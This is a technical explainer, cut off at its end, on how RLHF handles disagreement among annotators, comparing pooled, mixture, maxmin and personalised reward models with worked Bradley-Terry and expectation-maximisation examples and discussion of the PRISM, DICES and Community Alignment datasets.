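# Latent annotator types in preference data, and whether they justify mixture, maxmin or personalised reward models

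## Preference data, annotator types and four ways to use them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of turning a language model, which at first only predicts text, into an assistant whose answers people like. People called annotators judge the model's responses, and a training algorithm moves the model toward the ones they favour. Annotators often disagree, but developers usually pool all their judgments and fit a single model of what people prefer. Researchers have proposed several alternatives: a separate model for each type of annotator, a rule that protects whichever type fares worst, or a model for every individual. Which approach makes sense depends partly on what the disagreement consists of, which is harder to establish than it looks.

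### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF has three steps. In the first, annotators see a prompt with two or more responses and pick the best one. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

The second step fits a reward model, which gives each response a number meant to reflect how much people prefer it. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

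P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. A difference of 2 would give 88 percent, and a difference of zero gives an even chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

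The third step trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training maximises the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without this penalty, the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

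None of this takes account of which annotator made each choice. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when annotators come from groups with different preferences, a pooled reward model recovers the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose four annotators in five choose a brief answer over a thorough one 90 percent of the time, and the rest choose it 10 percent of the time. The pooled probability is 74 percent, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.05 in favour of brevity. The difference is 2.2 in the same direction for the majority and 2.2 in favour of thoroughness for the minority. The pooled model matches the overall choice rate exactly but fits neither group.

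### Latent types

A latent type is an unobserved group of annotators who share one reward function. Analysts infer it from the annotators' judgments, not their demographics. A mixture reward model consists of K reward functions, one for each type, and the share of the population that belongs to each type. Chakraborty and colleagues define their groups this way, as a hidden variable with a probability for each value, although they motivate the idea with differences between races, ages and genders. The definition doesn't require types to match demographic groups, so two neighbours of the same age and religion may belong to different types, and one type may include people from every census category.

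To fit a mixture, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to the reward function that makes that person's recorded choices most probable, then refit each reward function to the annotators assigned to it. They repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. The procedure works only if the data link several judgments to the same person. The analyst must also choose the number of types, K, in advance. Asking for two types will usually produce two, whether or not the annotators fall into two groups, so being able to fit a mixture is not evidence that types exist.

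### Three structures that produce disagreement

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose the brief answer and 40 the thorough one. They may form two separate groups, 60 who like brevity and 40 who like detail, with hardly anyone in between. A histogram of their tastes would then have two peaks, and a mixture with K = 2 would describe those tastes almost completely.

The same split could come from a continuum. Taste for brevity might vary smoothly, with most people near the middle and 60 of them slightly to one side. A two-type mixture would still cut them in half, but two people just either side of the cut would have more in common with each other than with the extremes of their own "type". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this shape. About 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses that the researchers had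 curated to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People varied a great deal, but their scores formed a single hump around the balanced position. That counts against a clean split on the two value dimensions the researchers analysed, though annotators could still form groups over something else, such as tone or length.

Finally, all 100 annotators might share one preference and express it on different scales. A simple model of a numerical rating is

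score = offset + slope × reward + noise

where the offset and slope belong to the annotator and the reward is common to everyone. One person gives two responses 90 and 80; another gives them 55 and 50. Their scores are far apart and their ranking is identical. Asking for comparisons removes the offset, which cancels in the difference, but the slope survives. With a common reward difference of 1, an annotator with a slope of 3 picks the better response 95 percent of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. A clustering algorithm could easily report these two as a decisive type and an indifferent type. In the imagined split, the 40 votes for the thorough answer would then be noise from people who, on the whole, lean toward the brief one. There is a limit to what scale use can explain, however. As long as slopes are positive, nobody with the shared preference chooses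 the worse response more than half the time, so an annotator who reliably does so really does prefer something else.

Anonymous choices cannot show why annotators disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50–50 split is equally compatible with annotators who all answer at random, with two firmly opposed halves, and with annotators who all see a tie but are forced by the interface to choose. Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the first two cases, because annotators who answer at random contradict themselves half the time and firmly opposed annotators never do. Letting annotators abstain reveals the ties. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, without annotator identities, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably recover how much reward differences vary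 between people. Repeated questions can show that a disagreement lasts, but not whether it comes from two groups or a smooth spread of preferences, since both can produce the same amount of lasting variation on one question.

### The three main datasets

What we can learn about annotator types therefore depends on who judged what, how often, and whether people judged the same items. Much of the evidence comes from three public datasets, which differ on all of these points.

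For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey and then usually held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. They rated up to four responses, drawn from a pool of 21 models, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the top-scoring model, which offered two responses at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings a person. Researchers can convert the scores into pairwise comparisons, with up to six pairs from four rated responses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable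 between people than rankings are, which is the same offset and slope problem as before.

PRISM's larger problem is that its participants rarely judged the same thing. If one person rates answers about recipes and another rates answers about abortion, their scores may differ because of taste, topic or how well the models handle each subject. Some prompts do mean the same thing. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of people asking whether God exists, seven of them religious and seven not, but even these people each read freshly generated responses. PRISM does have an unusual advantage, because 530 of its participants returned two years later to try models trained on their ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment.

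Unlike PRISM, DICES has many annotators judging the same conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and has two parts. In DICES-350, 123 annotators in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of them for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left a complete grid of 104 annotators by 350 conversations. In DICES-990, 173 annotators in the United States and India each judged a subset, and every conversation has 60 to 70 judgments. With a complete grid, an analyst can compare any two people directly, or compare agreement within a demographic group with agreement between its members and everyone else, as Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) do in *GRASP*.

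But DICES contains absolute safety labels, not preferences between responses. Its annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about whether a conversation contained problems such as harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. Two people could rank all 350 conversations identically from mildest to worst and still disagree about whether dozens of them are unsafe, because one has a lower threshold for answering "yes". The overall label amplifies this difference, because a single "yes" to any of the 16 safety questions in DICES-350 marks the whole conversation as unsafe. A cluster of annotators in DICES may therefore be a cluster of strict people. Their strictness may well reflect a value that a developer ought to respect, but it would take a further argument to show that they would choose different responses from other people.

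The third dataset, Community Alignment, comes from the same project as the five-country survey, but the survey's 15,000 respondents are not its annotators. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each of whom chose the best of four responses, sometimes to set prompts and sometimes to their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that when models generate four responses independently, the set includes one expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent, and they used this technique to build the dataset. Annotators cannot reveal a preference for a kind of response they are never shown. A failure to find types in PRISM might therefore come from a narrow range of responses,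 while any structure in Community Alignment will partly follow the contrasts its designers introduced.

| | PRISM | DICES-350 | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Score from 1 to 100 for each response | Safety answers about one conversation | Best of four responses |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 123, of whom 104 passed quality checks | 3,603 |
| Judgments per person | Median of 19 comparisons | All 350 conversations | Median of 67 comparisons |
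| Shared items | Almost none | All | 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators |

### Describing types and weighing them

Even if types exist and have been fitted well, someone must still decide how to use them. A mixture reward model describes the data, whereas adopting the maxmin objective is a decision about whose reward counts. That objective selects the policy whose lowest expected reward across types is as high as possible. The two are often treated as one method, perhaps because Chakraborty and colleagues proposed them together, but they are separate algorithms even in that paper. The first fits the types. The second repeatedly finds the type with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy in that type's favour, and its reward functions could come from any source. Chakraborty and colleagues say that learning several reward functions does not settle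 which single policy to train.

In an invented example, 80 percent of annotators (type A) like brevity and 20 percent (type B) like detail.

| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Balanced | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Developers who accept the same mixture can still choose different responses. One who maximises the average picks the brief response. One who follows maxmin picks the balanced response, and would still pick it if type B shrank to 1 percent of the population. One who personalises gives the brief response to type A and the thorough one to type B.

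Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, turn part of this choice into a dial. For N annotators with rewards r₁ to r_N, they define the aggregate reward as

(1/α) × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(α × rᵢ)]

When α is zero the formula gives the plain average, and as α falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For 100 annotators split as in the example, the brief response scores 1.43 and the balanced one 1.88 at α = −1, so the balanced response already wins well short of pure maxmin. A developer cannot determine α from the comparisons. Maxmin is one way to use a fitted mixture, so *maxmin versus mixture* is a misleading way to put the debate. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a line of research that follows this order, clustering users, learning several reward models, then combining them by maxmin or another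 rule from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A developer can instead keep several policies, or one policy that responds to the user's type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens this to moving from an election with a single winner to one with several.

The data constrain the maxmin choice less than the choice based on average reward. Adding 5 to all of type B's rewards in the table changes no predicted comparison, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward. The average still favours the brief response, but type A now has the lower reward in every row, so maxmin switches from the balanced response to the brief one. Anyone who uses maxmin therefore needs information beyond the comparisons to fix a common zero point for the types.

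There are four main positions on how to handle disagreement between annotators. The first is to fit one pooled reward model to everyone's judgments and accept the resulting compromise. The second is to fit a mixture reward model, on the view that a few types capture most of the disagreement that matters. The third is to train a single policy by maxmin, so that no type does badly for the sake of the others. The fourth is to give each person a personalised reward model, usually a shared part plus a few parameters of their own, on the view that people differ in ways no short list of types can capture.

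## The case for one pooled reward model

Pooling is the standard method, and there are good reasons for it. Much of what annotators judge isn't a matter of taste. Almost everyone prefers correct arithmetic to a mistake, and a real source to an invented one. If shared standards like these drive most choices, every annotator's judgments are evidence about the same reward function, and dividing them among several models wastes evidence. *WorldPM* (2025) found that pooled preference models improved with more parameters and more data on objective and adversarial tests. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) traced its whole gain in accuracy over a base reward model on Community Alignment to a direction that all annotators share.

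The premise is weaker for subjective questions, where *WorldPM* found no such improvement. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on writing preferences after neutralising signs of objective quality, and standard reward models predicted only 52.7 percent of the choices, barely better than chance. But reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8 percent. These models also apply one standard to everyone, so much of the shortfall came from the kind of model, not from disagreement between people. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring either response. It concluded that people have no unified preferences on subjective queries. This is weak evidence, because a language model can think of a reason to like either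 response even when nearly everyone picks the same one.

Pooling is also simple. It uses every comparison and needs no record of who made it. Splitting the data quickly adds work. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that learning separately for every combination of K overlapping groups can mean up to 2^K learning problems, or 1,024 for ten groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe shouldn't get an answer chosen to suit the type a developer has assigned them to. With one public model, developers don't have to assign anyone to a type, and outsiders can examine the same model that everybody uses.

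If there is to be one policy, maximising average reward is a natural goal. Many sets of rewards can be consistent with the same comparisons, and a rule that combines the types' rewards for a response into one number may rank responses differently depending on which set is used. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant always gives the same ranking. Maxmin does not, which is why adding 5 to one type's rewards could change its choice in the earlier example. Weighting people equally gives the average reward. Pooling would therefore be easy to defend if it estimated that average, but in general it doesn't.

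### What the pooled model estimates

Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B by 1 reward unit, and 30 percent prefer B by 4. The larger group chooses A 73.1 percent of the time and the smaller group chooses it 1.8 percent of the time. As in the earlier example, the pooled model fits the share-weighted average of these probabilities:

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.52

A wins, with a pooled reward about 0.07 higher than B's. But the average reward difference is

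0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

so B is better on average by half a unit.

The discrepancy arises because the logistic function flattens out. A person who prefers B by 4 units already picks it 98 percent of the time, so a stronger preference can barely raise that rate. If the smaller group preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the pooled probability of A would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512, and A would still win.

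Even a reward gap of 0.07 can have a large effect if the developer optimises hard. The best policy under the Kullback-Leibler penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of a constant times its reward, and the constant grows as the penalty weakens. If A and B start out equally likely, the policy gives A 52 percent of the time when the constant is 1 and 97 percent of the time when it is 50.

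More anonymous data wouldn't help, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.07 would produce the same proportion of choices, and in that population A really is better on average.

### Why pooling behaves like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. They prove that when there is hidden context, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives.

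*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting rewards rank responses by how often they win against a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward.

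The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every response. Real reward models compute all their rewards from shared parameters, which can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other one.

With two responses, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, but with three the results can differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people out of five prefer red to green and green to blue, while the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a pooled model ranks red first, although three of the five like blue best.

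It is debatable whether this is a mistake, since red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, while critics usually complain that it rewards blandness. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, the scores would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win.

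Pooling can be partly defended on this point. *Condorcet consistency* requires that a response which beats every other in a majority vote should win, and the colour example violates it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF satisfies this requirement when a single person labels each comparison, which is common in practice. But the "majority" is then whoever happened to do the labelling, so we learn little from this about what most of the population wants.

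Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without noise, the Borda count replaces each person's reward for a response with the response's percentile among all the alternatives, then averages over people. A favourite gets the same percentile whether the person likes it slightly or enormously more than the runner-up. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Pooling trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which spares most users a small annoyance but greatly harms a few. They also point out that ignoring intensity can protect people, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

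Pooling recovers the average ranking in some heterogeneous populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, it does so if people's deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. Roughly, pooling works if people disagree about every response to the same degree, but it can fail if some responses are more polarising than others.

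### Compromises nobody asked for

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. A model fitted to their pooled choices favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. Similarly, a small language model trained on the mixed judgments of two synthetic annotators, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones, produced many medium-length sentences. When the judgments came from one synthetic annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

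A compromise isn't always so bad. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally common types judge summaries:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because it beats each of the others about 50.3 percent of the time. Pooling therefore ranks it first, which is the worst choice by average reward. A developer who cared most about the worst-off annotator type would also choose it.

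A pooled ranking can depend on which alternatives the annotators happened to see, which is harder to defend. This can happen when annotators have different reward functions, but not when they all share one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* constructs a case with three responses in which raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. The paper also estimates rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and varies how often each answer option appears as an alternative. The Borda ranking could change in 306 of the questions, about 20 percent, and the top answer changed in 136. At least for questions like these, then, the ranking usually doesn't depend on how the alternatives are sampled.

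### Predicting a distribution of rewards

The remedy in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper is distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing a over b becomes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

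where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range marks a response that people, or instructions, judge differently. More data will not narrow it, because it represents disagreement and not uncertainty about the estimate.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The criterion is a hidden context for a reward model that isn't given it. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for one trained on both. This drop allowed the method to detect the conflict between the criteria without any labels for it.

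They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of these prompts. Distributional models did slightly worse when judged by their means. Scoring each response by the bottom 1 percent of its predicted range reduced the rate to 13 percent for the better distributional model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

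This is a useful warning system for a developer who wants to keep pooling, but it doesn't uncover types. The formula treats the rewards of a and b as independent draws, so it cannot represent that the same people who love one response hate the other. It also doesn't recover average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do that from anonymous comparisons.

### How much average reward pooling can lose

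*Distortion of AI Alignment* quantifies how much average utility an alignment method can lose. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half of the achievable average utility. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a constant β shared by everyone. When β is large, even small differences in utility produce reliable choices. The main bounds also assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

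If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large. To see why, imagine that a small minority gets utility 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets nothing from that response and a tiny utility from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every response beats every other exactly half the time. The data then give no clue which response the minority loves, although it has the highest average utility by exactly this factor.

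*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It looks for a policy whose responses would win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy, and it does this without fitting rewards. In the colour example it picks blue, which beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. In this analysis, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, both have the same, higher distortion.

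| Method | Policy may move any distance from the starting model | Policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Exponential in β on some problems |

These are approximations for large β. If a person picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6. The exact bound for Nash learning is then 2.34, and the upper bound for RLHF without a distance limit is about 5.5. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF with a distance limit has no bound that depends only on β.

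The exponential result needs an awkward set-up in which nearly all the comparisons involve some response c that the starting model almost never produces. The fitted rewards then depend mostly on comparisons with c and can put two other responses, a and b, in the wrong order. The policy can't move far enough from the starting model to produce c, so it produces a or b instead, and the wrong order makes it favour the worse of the two.

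It is safer to collect comparisons between responses that the model in training is likely to give than to reuse old comparisons between other models' responses. Collecting new ones removes the mismatch on which the proof depends, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how badly RLHF can do without that mismatch. Nash learning has the better guarantee where people disagree strongly, but it wouldn't fix the 70/30 example, because A wins 52 percent of the comparisons and Nash learning would choose it too. All of these numbers describe the worst possible population and are not estimates of the loss from pooling on PRISM or any other real dataset.

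### What annotator information changes

DPO's implicit reward for a response is how much more probable training has made it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that this reward also ranks responses by Borda count, so DPO need not recover the average-reward ranking either.

If the dataset links even pairs of judgments by the same person, a developer can estimate how much reward differences vary between people, for the same reason that repeated questions separate lasting disagreement from noise. The developer can then use the estimated variance to approximately correct DPO for the flattening of the logistic function. Halpern and colleagues report that, in simplified models of choice, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types.

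At the other extreme, one annotator of every type labels every comparison. The average ranking can then be recovered by training only on the comparisons where they all agree. For example, if one of two equally common types prefers A by 1 and the other prefers B by 4, both choose A 1.3 percent of the time and both choose B 26.4 percent of the time. The ratio is about 1 to 20, or e^−3, and −3 is the sum of the two reward differences (1 and −4). The other 72 percent of the data, where the types disagree, goes unused. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with more than three types, every loss function of this direct kind that finds the right policy must discard the disagreements.

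Its experiment with a real language model suggests that pooling can reduce accuracy only modestly. The researchers relabelled HH-RLHF as if three types of annotator preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on the result. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward in 89.6 percent of test cases, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9 percent. For DPO the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent. The types were synthetic and differed only in preferred length, so the loss from pooling could be larger or smaller with real disagreements.

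A developer who wants to use all the data can fit a reward model for each annotator type, average the models, relabel the comparisons with the average, and train one policy on those labels. So even a developer who wants a single policy may have a reason to model the differences between annotators.

Response times are another possible source of information about how strongly annotators hold their preferences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard psychological model in which people decide faster when they care more. In the 70/30 example, the people who prefer B by 4 units would tend to answer quickly, which indicates a strength of preference that can't be seen from their choices alone. They prove that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous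 and answers only once. But the proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a person who is merely decisive would look like one with strong preferences. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between rewards at different times, not on language model responses, and the standard preference datasets don't record response times.

### Losses from pooling and losses from having one policy

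The 70/30 example separates two kinds of loss. If each person gets a reward of zero from the response they like less, each member of the larger group gets 1 from A and each member of the smaller group gets 4 from B.

| Who gets what | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.7 |
| Everyone gets B | 1.2 |
| Each person gets the response they prefer | 1.9 |

Pooling, followed by strong optimisation, gives everyone A. Better information about intensity would let the developer switch to B and gain 0.5. No single policy can gain the remaining 0.7, however good its reward model, because 70 percent of people would still get the response they like less.

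Several of the problems with pooling therefore have remedies that keep one policy for everyone. Pooled rewards depend on which alternatives people saw because a single set of Bradley-Terry rewards is fitted to mixed preferences, whereas Nash learning keeps its guarantee however the developer samples the pairs. Both methods neglect the intensity of preferences because the choices are anonymous, but linked judgments or response times can reduce this problem. These remedies don't resolve conflicts of taste. In the lukewarm coffee example, a developer who knew both drinkers' preferences perfectly could serve either hot or iced coffee, but one drinker would still be disappointed. A minority can lose out because of such conflicts as well as through the errors of a single reward model, for which Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound.

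Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which pooling does no damage. Two equally common types each get utility 1 from a different response and 0 from the other. Any policy that ignores type has an average utility of one half, so pooling can't lead to a worse one, but a policy that conditions on each person's type achieves 1.

They also measured the difference on real ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For each group, they divided the best average utility a fixed policy could give it by the utility it received. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone and 1.08 under a policy that took account of group membership. That group therefore received about 78 percent of its best fixed-policy utility in the first case and about 93 percent in the second. The method requires each person's group memberships,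 both in training and in use, and the groups have to predict preferences. If they don't, its worst-case guarantee is no better than a single policy's.

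## The case for a mixture of reward models

The group-aware policy for the coffee data required each person's group memberships in advance. A mixture reward model infers the groups from the judgments.

The main attraction of a mixture of reward models is that it pools data from annotators of the same type. A dataset of 1,500 people with 19 comparisons each, roughly the size of PRISM, contains 28,500 comparisons. If the annotators form three equally common types, each type's reward function can be trained on 9,500 of them, whereas a model fitted to one person alone would have 19.

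People can also inspect and debate three reward functions, which nobody could do with 1,500 personal models. A developer can publish what each type prefers and how common it is, and critics can object that one type is just careless annotators.

A mixture can also show that a minority exists. In the earlier example, the pooled model recorded a 74 percent preference for brief answers, which could easily describe a population that mildly prefers them. A mixture would show that one annotator in five picks the thorough answer 90 percent of the time.

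### The mixture likelihood

Suppose annotator i makes several comparisons and, in the jth, chooses response w_ij over response l_ij. If type k has population share p_k and reward function r_k, the probability of all this annotator's choices is

L_i = Σ_k p_k × Π_j σ(r_k(w_ij) − r_k(l_ij))

where σ is the logistic function, Σ_k adds over the K types and Π_j multiplies over the comparisons. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of L_i over all annotators. Fitting the mixture means finding the shares and reward functions that make it as large as possible.

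The product is inside the sum because each annotator keeps the same type throughout. Choosing the brief response nine times out of ten is fairly likely for someone who likes brevity and very unlikely for someone who likes detail, although no single choice is enough to identify the annotator's type. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the product has one factor, and L_i becomes the share-weighted average probability that a pooled model is fitted to match.

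### Expectation-maximisation with four annotators

If we knew everyone's type, we could fit each reward function separately, and if we knew the reward functions, we could work out everyone's probable type. Expectation-maximisation starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and colleagues (1999) with using it to fit Bradley-Terry models to latent groups.

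Suppose four annotators each compare a brief answer with a thorough one on three prompts. Ana picks the brief answer three times, Ben twice, Chloe once and Dev never. We assume there are two types of annotator, and that the reward difference between the answers is the same on every prompt within a type. Each type can then be described by its probability of choosing the brief answer. We guess that this probability is 0.75 for type 1 and 0.25 for type 2, and that each type makes up half of the annotators.

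The expectation step calculates how probable each type is for each annotator. Ben's choices have a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.141 under type 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047 under type 2, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of type 1.

| Annotator | Brief choices | Odds of type 1 to type 2 | Weight on type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 3 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Ben | 2 of 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
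| Chloe | 1 of 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| Dev | 0 of 3 | 1 to 27 | 0.04 |

The maximisation step refits each type, counting each annotator's choices in proportion to these weights. The new share of type 1 is the average weight, which is still one half. Its new probability of choosing the brief answer is

(0.96 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.04 × 0) / (3 × 2) ≈ 0.77

and the figure for type 2 is 0.23. Repeating both steps moves the probabilities to about 0.79 and 0.21, where they stop changing.

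Hard assignment, which Chakraborty and colleagues use, puts each annotator entirely in the most probable type. Ana and Ben go to type 1, where five of the six choices are brief, a rate of 0.83. Chloe and Dev go to type 2, where the rate is 0.17. The assignments don't change after that. Hard assignment makes the types look further apart because it treats Ben as certainly type 1, when the odds are only about 3 to 1. It takes less compute, since each comparison trains one reward function instead of all K. Hard and soft assignment nearly agree when every annotator has made many informative choices.

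With a real reward model, the maximisation step trains a neural network on weighted comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) apply the soft version to DPO, so they train a language model for each type and no separate reward model. They assume that annotators' types are unrelated to the prompts they see, which is doubtful for PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts.

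Another approach is to cluster people first and then fit the reward functions. *Latent Preference Bandits* applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to numerical rewards, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster. This compared favourably with expectation-maximisation in the paper's experiments. But on slider scores like PRISM's, k-means would partly sort people by how high or low they tend to score overall.

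### Starting points and the number of types

Expectation-maximisation never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a poor solution. If both types start at 0.5, every annotator gets a weight of one half, refitting gives 0.5 again, and the types never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start with K copies of the same language model and equal shares. With exact updates these copies would stay identical, so some randomness in training has to make them differ.

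Different starting points can also lead to different types. Suppose hard assignment starts at 0.9 and 0.5 in the four-person example. The algorithm assigns only Ana to type 1, and refitting gives probabilities of 1 and 0.33. The assignments then stop changing, so the algorithm reports one person who always prefers brevity and three who lean toward detail. The recorded choices have a probability of 0.0033 under this solution and 0.0045 under the even split, but the algorithm cannot reach the even split from here. Developers usually run it from many random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. If runs with similar likelihoods produce very different types, a developer shouldn't rely much on any of them.

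Likelihood alone can't determine K, because adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood. In the example, two types make the twelve choices 1.8 times as probable as one type does, but the second type adds two parameters, its choice probability and a share. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule, the likelihood must rise by a factor of about 2.7 for each added parameter, or 7.4 for two, so the criterion selects one type in the example.

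For large models, held-out accuracy is a more natural way to choose K, the number of types. The analyst sets aside some comparisons from each annotator, fits the mixture with different values of K, and keeps the value that best predicts the held-out choices. That value may not match the number of groups that exist. If taste varies smoothly, two types will often predict better than one and five better than two, and the best K will tend to rise as the dataset grows.

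### PAL: people as blends

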